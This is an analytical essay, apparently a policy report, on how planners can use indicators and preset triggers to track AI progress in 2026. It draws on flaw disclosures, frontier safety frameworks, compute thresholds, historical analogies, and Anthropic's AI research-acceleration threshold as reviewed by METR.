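Disclosures of software flaws rose sharply after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found similar rises in individual projects. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5, at least 18 of them found by AI.

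The rise in disclosed flaws is good evidence that AI's hacking skills worked outside tests, but it reflects effort as well as ability. Anthropic had announced up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. The link to AI is also unclear in some of the data. Microsoft's disclosures were running at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, but only 1.3 percent of them mentioned AI. Microsoft publishes flaws when it fixes them, which can be well after they were discovered.

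Evidence of harm has grown much less. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that disclosed flaws rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while flaws known to have been exploited rose 10 percent. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

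Defenders may have fixed flaws before attackers could use them, or the attacks may still be coming, since exploitation often follows disclosure by months or years. A poll of individuals would also miss many attacks on companies and governments. A security agency that waits for incidents to rise could lose the time it needs to prepare.

Another sign of rapid change came from mathematics, where Epoch AI found that the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI. Monthly preprints in combinatorics also rose, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value.

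Famous open problems are a better test of value but are solved too rarely to show a trend. In August, METR judged the Millennium Prize Problems too sparse to use because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven public measures of algorithmic efficiency. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving by about 50 rating points a year. AI may have helped less with this kind of work, or laboratories may have kept their best improvements secret. Planners therefore can't use the public record to rule out faster progress inside laboratories.

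### Which indicators repeat one signal

RAND's report recommends combining several imperfect signals instead of looking for one perfect measure. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are related. If n indicators are equally noisy and each pair has a correlation of ρ between its errors, averaging them is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent indicators

A planner would learn more from two indicators with unrelated errors than from four whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, because those four provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent indicators.

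Benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons largely provide the same information because they cover many of the same models and types of task. A forecast that extends one of these trends adds little new evidence. Capital and computing power are also closely linked. Inside a laboratory, spending on agents, the amount of code and the number of experiments can all rise when staff get a better model.

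Counts of disclosed flaws and mathematics papers provide more independent support for benchmark results, because people outside the laboratories produce the evidence and developers cannot raise the counts by training on a test. But both counts rose in the months after Anthropic released or shared much stronger models. The increases show that AI had become more useful in two fields, but they don't establish that future models will improve faster.

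A planner could judge whether progress has changed pace by combining time horizons with a test whose questions developers have never seen and a count of results outside the laboratory. Computing power helps identify the source of a change. If models improve faster while computing power grows at its old rate, developers are probably getting more from each chip, and a planner who tracks only chips will miss the change. A security agency assessing danger should track both disclosed and exploited flaws, because a rise in disclosures alone could mean that defenders are finding more flaws before attackers use them.

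## Do triggers set in advance shorten the delay?

An organization can watch the right indicators and still lose months arguing about what they mean. Planners set triggers in advance so that most of the argument happens before the evidence arrives. Experts disagree about how much AI planners should rely on action triggers, which require a step chosen in advance, rather than reassessment triggers, which require only a review.

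### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments for AI in 2023, argued for them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer or regulator decides in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays release or further development.

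Karnofsky calls the dangerous ability a tripwire. His main example is a model that could coach a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests imagining a person with about $50,000 and six months who, with the model's help, would have a more than 10 percent chance of success. The developer would then have to make sure that even determined users could not get such advice and that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the model.

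People who disagree about when an ability will arrive can still agree on such a commitment, because it requires safeguards soon if the ability arrives next year and little more than testing if it never does. It also gives a company a deadline to plan around. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing their safeguards in time.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, would reserve tripwires for threats that could do tens or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage and whose safeguards take long preparation. A developer can install a cheap safeguard at the first hint of danger, without a trigger. Karnofsky also proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the weapons example, a model might have to guide an amateur through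 a harmless task of equal difficulty. If a model passes, no practical test can show that it lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer should act as if the model has it.

Karnofsky conceded from the start that voluntary commitments were unlikely to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. He also thought such commitments suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He allowed for an escape clause that would release a developer from its commitments if a rival without similar ones was close to building a stronger model, so that the developer would not lose its lead to a reckless competitor.

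### RAND's case against tripwires

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises against using indicators as tripwires for automatic responses. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when models cross them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Models have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

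That history is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows what happens without triggers. Governments had not promised to act when those milestones arrived.

A better objection is that thresholds are hard to specify. Suppose a government had promised in 2020 to act once a model matched human experts on MMLU, who score around 90 percent. Many models have scored just below that, so the trigger might not have fired even while models improved greatly at other things.

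RAND nevertheless recommends explicit triggers for reassessment. It says, for example, that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second example shows that even a reassessment trigger is hard to write. In OpenAI's research organization, agents accounted for about 76 percent of all working hours by August 2026 but did very little of the high-level planning, so a planner could reasonably argue either that the trigger had been met or that it was far from being met.

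The two positions are closer than they appear, because a review needs much less certainty than an irreversible step. An alarm from a statistical test that is often wrong could be a good reason to spend two weeks checking a plan, though it would be a poor reason to cancel a product. Action triggers make sense where the right step is already clear, takes a long time, and does less harm if taken too early than too late.

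RAND's report makes a similar distinction. It recommends that security measures respond, before a model's release, to what the model demonstrably can do, and that policies for workers respond to observed effects on jobs and wages. Governments would still have to build the systems for helping workers beforehand, since that takes years.

RAND would have officials choose a response after the review, when they know more. But Karnofsky originally wanted the response settled earlier, partly because a company under commercial pressure may choose badly. A planner can combine these approaches by setting an early trigger for reassessment and a later trigger for action that the review can adjust.

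### When the trigger has to fire

Suppose a safeguard takes 6 months to build, and a laboratory must have it ready when models reach a 40-hour time horizon. The laboratory has to start while the horizon is still six months short of 40 hours:

trigger = 40 × 2^(−6/d)

Here *d* is the doubling time in months. If horizons double every four months, they will double one and a half times while the laboratory builds the safeguard, so the trigger should be set at about 14 hours. A planner who assumes seven months would set it at about 22 hours.

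If the true doubling time is four months, the horizon climbs from 22 to 40 hours in only 3.4 months. The laboratory then finishes the safeguard about 2.6 months late. More generally,

months late = build time × (1 − actual doubling time / assumed doubling time)

The result of this formula depends on the build time but not on the 40-hour requirement. A safeguard that took two years to build would be over ten months late.

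| Doubling time the planner assumes | Trigger | Result if doubling takes 4 months | Result if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 hours | On time | 4.5 months early |
| 7 months | 22 hours | 2.6 months late | On time |

A trigger set in advance depends on the assumption it is meant to check. If a planner sets it assuming AI progress will continue at its old pace, and that pace has ended, the alarm will come late.

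An organization can choose the threshold by comparing how bad it would be to act too late with how bad it would be to act too early. If both doubling times are equally likely, the 14-hour trigger is better whenever a month without the safeguard is more than about 1.75 times as bad as having it a month too early. A safeguard against weapons of mass destruction easily meets that condition, but an office expansion may not.

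The planner could also add a reassessment trigger at, say, 10 hours, and at that point estimate the pace again and move the action trigger if necessary. With a four-month doubling time, the planner would have two months to do this before the horizon reached 14 hours.

Real measurements give less warning, because record-setting models have arrived about three months apart and the best score can jump past a threshold. A planner who wants six clear months even after a three-month gap between records has to set the action trigger at about 8 hours. METR also considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the test could not reliably detect when a model reached the 22-hour trigger that a planner with the slower assumption would have chosen.

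Anthropic ran into both difficulties. Its first policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. If horizons double every four months, they grow 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six, so the longer interval allows better tests but delays the warning.

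### The parts of a usable trigger

A threshold is only one of six things an organization has to settle in advance. The example in the table uses the 14-hour trigger.

| Part | Question it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What does the organization watch? | METR's time horizon at 50 percent success |
| Threshold | Which value counts? | 14 hours |
| Judge | Who declares that a model has crossed it? | A named officer outside the product teams |
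| Action | What must happen next? | Staff start building the safeguard |
| Deadline | By when? | Within two weeks of METR's estimate |
| Default | What happens if the evidence is unclear? | Staff start unless the whole error range is below 14 hours |

The choice of default can affect whether a safeguard is ready in time. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A laboratory that looked only at the central estimate would not have started work until May, when METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about a month after Anthropic announced the model. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have reached 40 hours a little over four months later, and the safeguard would have been almost two months late. With the default in the table, work would have started after the Opus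 4.6 estimate, about six and a half months before models reached 40 hours. The same default would also start work too early in many cases, because the error ranges are so wide.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compares how companies define dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much a model contributes to "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

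Anterola and colleagues propose translating both into expected harm, which for each type of attack is

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A common unit would make thresholds easier to compare and audit, but little of the data it requires exists. The researchers estimate the world's annual losses from cybercrime at $500 billion, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised those losses by a tenth, the added harm could be from $10 billion to $100 billion. The researchers stress that their calculations are illustrations, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

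### What happened when models neared the thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In a METR review of 12 such policies, cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release, and eight had conditions for halting development. These counts show that developers set triggers in advance, but not that anyone acted sooner.

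Events at three companies are more informative. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the next table come from the companies' own safety documents for each model.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training | Stronger safeguards, as a precaution |
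| June 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold for help with cyberattacks | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | "High" in biology | Stronger safeguards, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | "High" in cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards, as a precaution |

Anthropic's case is the best documented. In October 2024 the company described the safeguards it planned for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of its two working standards. They included classifiers, models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply the safeguards to its next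 top model whether or not tests had shown they were needed. It released Claude Opus 4 with the new safeguards on May 22, seven months after publishing its plans.

This is the strongest evidence that a trigger can shorten the delay, because the safeguards were in place before anyone had established that the model was dangerous. Waiting for proof would have taken much longer. Karnofsky, who wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026 after joining Anthropic, reports there that nine months of further work, including a large randomized trial, had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high.

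Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on these topics. The work required many departments that had other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, and staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests and decide which customers deserved exemptions. Having a public goal that the leadership supported helped settle the resulting arguments. Karnofsky helped invent the approach and so has a stake in its success, but his account is more credible because it also describes failures. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

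The record on security is more mixed. Eight days before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Karnofsky considers full protection against skilled employees unrealistic in the time available, and he may be right. But a commitment is fairly weak if the company can narrow the required action just before it is due.

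OpenAI's designations also led to safeguards that were ready when the models came out. In both cases, the company acted without definitive evidence that the model had the ability in question. A month before releasing ChatGPT agent, it warned that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level in biology. This fits the view that triggers help companies prepare. But OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic, which had introduced similar protections two months earlier, and there is no similar developer without a framework to compare it with.

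Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical thresholds to give itself time to prepare, so the alert thresholds resemble reassessment triggers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one, the company committed to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but it has not published enough dates to show how much time the warning saved. The clearest gain for outsiders so far is better documentation.

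### When the required action is out of reach

Anthropic's more ambitious triggers did much less. Its policy implied that the company would have to protect models at the next levels of danger against theft by governments. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development or nearly pausing it, possibly for years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes staff choosing between ambitious projects that would probably fail and small improvements that would not meet the requirement.

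The harsh consequence also affected the measurement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. The incentive is still a serious flaw in any trigger judged by people who would suffer from the required action, and the flaw gets worse the more harm the action would do them.

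Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A later revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to delay its models whenever safeguards are not ready. Instead, it sets public goals, which are "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress toward them.

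In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both reactions seem fair, because the rewrite made the policy describe more accurately what Anthropic would do, but also showed that the original commitments did not bind the company once it changed its mind.

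Some evidence suggests that the softer goals work. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as the outside researchers it pays. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, so the early finish may show only that the deadline was generous. Karnofsky would defend that choice because he thinks an ambitious but achievable target motivates people better than an impossible one.

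Some of the most important restrictions of 2026 had no matching trigger set in advance. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, but the company's policy had no threshold for hacking. Anterola and colleagues note that an earlier version of the policy had put off defining one and that the February rewrite dropped the subject. The company acted quickly without such a commitment, though years of testing for other dangers may have helped it spot the problem.

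Anthropic's pause in November is harder to interpret. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on November 30. Three weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by July.

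The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic had given up its general commitment to pause nine months earlier. Its website still listed the July version of the policy as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps toward Amodei's proposed legislation, which would include limits on the speed of AI development. The pause therefore looks more like a new decision than the automatic result of a trigger, though the threshold may have forced the company to discuss pausing.

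### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the finished model can do. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ operations in training has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reducing them, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most capable.

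American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required reporting on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how reasoning models weakened these thresholds. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token,

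6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's training computation was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added only a little more, yet R1 roughly matched o1, one of the strongest models in the world a few weeks earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which was much worse at mathematics, took about six times as much computation to train.

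Reasoning models are only part of the explanation, because developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a fixed level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations to train needs only about 10²⁴, and the law no longer covers it. Reasoning models widened the gap between a model's ability and the computation counted, because neither threshold includes the computation a model uses to answer.

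European officials have partly adapted. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to train a model further. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. This is a sensible default for cases like R1, but it brings back the disputes about capability that the compute threshold had avoided, and settling them takes time.

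The American reporting duty gave officials information they would not otherwise have had, so a compute threshold can give a government evidence sooner. It is much harder to find a case in which officials changed a plan sooner after a model crossed such a threshold. A slightly outdated number may be good enough for deciding which developers must report, but it is a poor signal that AI has become more dangerous.

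### The Bank of England's unemployment threshold

Central banks have used public thresholds with much better data. In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5 percent until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank expected the fall to take about three years. It also listed conditions that would cancel the promise, such as a forecast of high inflation. The Bank stressed that reaching 7 percent would not automatically cause a rise.

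Unemployment fell much faster than forecast. In January 2014, five months after the announcement, official figures showed it at 7.1 percent. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with guidance based on a wider range of measures of spare capacity in the economy. The rate was below 7 percent by the spring.

The Bank had wrongly assumed that falling unemployment would mean the economy was about to overheat. Output per worker was weak, so employers hired many more people than the Bank had expected for the amount of growth. The Bank first raised its interest rate in November 2017, more than three years after unemployment had passed the threshold. A rule that raised rates automatically in 2014 would have relied on a relationship that no longer held.

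This supports RAND's preference for reassessment. The threshold gave the Bank a public reason to reexamine its view of the labor market within months, while leaving it free to keep rates unchanged. But the Bank was already updating its forecasts every quarter, and in November 2013 it had brought forward the date when it expected unemployment to reach the threshold. It would probably have noticed the fall in unemployment without a threshold. The episode is therefore better evidence that a reassessment trigger can prevent a mistaken action than that it helps an organization notice a broken assumption sooner.

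The parallel with time horizons is fairly close. A laboratory might set a trigger at a 14-hour time horizon because it believes 40-hour models would be dangerous. If models improve quickly at tidy programming tasks but not at the work that would make them dangerous, the trigger will fire too early. Building a safeguard too soon would waste some money, but halting development on the same evidence would cost far more.

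### London's flood defenses

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, protects London and the surrounding area from tidal floods. Its planners did not know how fast the sea would rise, so they prepared several sequences of flood defense works for different rates. They monitor ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defenses and how often the Thames Barrier closes. They review the results every five years and the whole plan every ten.

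The plan uses the same arithmetic as the 14-hour trigger. Engineers set the decision date by estimating when a defense will stop being adequate and subtracting the time it takes to plan and build a replacement. If the sea rises faster, the decision has to come sooner. After the first full review, the agency brought forward the date for raising defenses in inner London from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the deadline for choosing what will replace or improve the barrier by 2070.

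This is easier than planning for AI for two reasons. Tide gauges have measured the same quantity for generations, whereas METR had to revise its test after less than a year. The planners also have plenty of time between reviews, since five years is only one-sixth of the 30 years between the barrier decision and 2070. At the same ratio, a safeguard that takes six months to build would need a review every month.

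The review brought a deadline forward by 15 years, with more than 25 years still to go. That is good evidence that monitored triggers can make an organization revise its plan early. It is not yet clear whether they also make it act early, because the authorities still have to fund the work and finish raising the defenses by 2050.

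## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Under frontier safety frameworks, the developer usually decides whether a threshold has been crossed. The best-documented example is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a company's models cross it, they may soon improve much faster than anyone outside the company has planned for. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote this threshold, published two reports on how close its models were to it, and let METR review both.

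### The changing definition

Anthropic began 2026 with the definitions in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and replaced them in February with those in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The July entry in the table follows Cotra's paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

| In force | What would cross the threshold | What had to follow |
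|---|---|---|
| Until February 24 | Lower level: a model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Stricter security, and a written case that the model would not pursue dangerous goals of its own |
| Until February 24 | Higher level: a model that can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Security strong enough to stop theft by governments |
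| From February 24 | A model that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in key fields, including AI | Risk reports and public safety goals, but no automatic halt |
| From July 8 | Overall progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | As in February |

Effective scaling means growth in training computation, adjusted for better methods. Under version 2.2, "dramatic" meant making two years of progress in one, measured against the average for 2018 to 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year.

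The July definition has two advantages. It measures results, so the company does not have to decide whether a model could replace a particular employee. It also uses a stricter baseline. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI could do very little research. A threshold based on the slower pace of earlier years could have been crossed for reasons unrelated to AI speeding up its own development.

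When a company redefines a threshold while approaching it, the crossing becomes hard to date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new definition.

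### A survey of 16 employees

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Models had saturated most of the company's tests of their ability to work alone. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

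METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. One objection was that the sample was too small. If 18 percent of the staff thought a model could do a certain job, a random sample of 15 employees would still miss all of them one time in 20. Those employees may also be the ones who have learned to get the most from the model.

METR also criticized the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers. If a survey asks only whether a model can replace a researcher, employees can keep answering no while the model takes over more and more of the job. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

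Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are also unreliable. METR cited its own research on similar surveys, and developers in its 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's employees did the same, AI's real contribution would be smaller than they reported, and Anthropic's reassuring conclusion would be more likely to hold. But Anthropic could not know that people still overestimated AI's help, and employees may also hesitate to give an answer that would cause their employer trouble.

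Even an honestly reported figure can be ambiguous. Anthropic later reported that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this could mean the model helps staff as much as being able to think, write and hold meetings four times as fast without AI. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. Employees may have meant only that they finished certain tasks four times as fast, which would speed up research much less.

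METR's most important objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If AI makes 80 percent of a researcher's work ten times as fast and does nothing for the rest, the researcher works about 3.6 times as fast overall, even though the model cannot replace anyone. Thomas Kwa guesses that a gain of about that size would double the pace of research.

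Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a no. With 16 respondents, this hardly changes the statistics, but nobody at the company had caught the error in the evidence for its main conclusion.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Most of this evidence appeared after Anthropic had released the model. Based on Anthropic's original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but its method could easily have missed a more dangerous model.

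### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on August 14. According to one reading, in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) adds that the company reported signs of acceleration and had an internal model, apparently stronger than Mythos, that it did not plan to release.

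*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, both of which METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

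The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. A reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, which would leave a planner plenty of time, while 1.97 leaves almost none. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high is a reason not to announce a crossing, but a weaker reason to withhold the number, especially since the company's own definition covers expected as well as observed progress.

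METR published its review of the report's research section on November 5. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the danger is still low. If the models had crossed it, readers didn't find out until almost four months later, which at the recent pace is long enough for time horizons to nearly double.

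Anthropic's public position had also shifted by then. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, issued that same week, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a separate and much deeper assessment the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of its methods and figures. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free,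 mostly to analyze the data.

METR's access was limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth rate of the scores since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, one useful date was the day most employees got access.

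| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grown at its old pace. A single jump would not by itself mean that later models will arrive sooner. That reading no longer fits the data once unreleased internal models are included.

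The lower figure for all developers has more than one possible explanation. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also really have sped up more than its competitors. A government planning for the whole industry should therefore be slower to adopt a doubled pace than a company competing with Anthropic should be.

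Even the main estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had doubled its pace. If we read its interval as a range of belief, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above two, before accounting for the other ways of doing the analysis. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower. It covered well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it applied to other work.

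METR also listed reasons the true acceleration could be lower, including the possibility that Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow. The acceleration could be higher if full automation is closer than it appears. Models are also saturating more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, so this measurement will become harder to repeat.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Anthropic's threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

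Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold depends on how one reads the definition. On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of only 1.8. With the same 80 percent share, progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast to meet the strict reading. But Cotra's paraphrase requires only that the doubling be "plausibly attributable" to AI, and 80 percent is easily enough for that.

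A doubling of overall progress also requires a much larger change in researchers' work than it seems to. Cotra treats AI ability as the product of training computation and better methods. If computation grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration:

required speedup in methods = 2 + (growth from computation / growth from methods)

The growth rates on the right are from before the acceleration. If methods supplied half of the old growth, they must now improve 3 times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra uses a speedup of 2 to 3 times for methods, which requires 4 to 9 times the contribution from researchers.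 Cotra then raises that estimate to about 10 times because new ideas become harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12-fold, which Cotra found surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support, because Cotra's assumptions are very uncertain and people judge their own speed badly. It does show why a survey of individual productivity can't be compared directly with a threshold for overall progress. Staff could truthfully say that they work four times as fast while the company is still well short of doubling its overall rate of progress.

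METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this evidence because confidential details could help other developers move faster.

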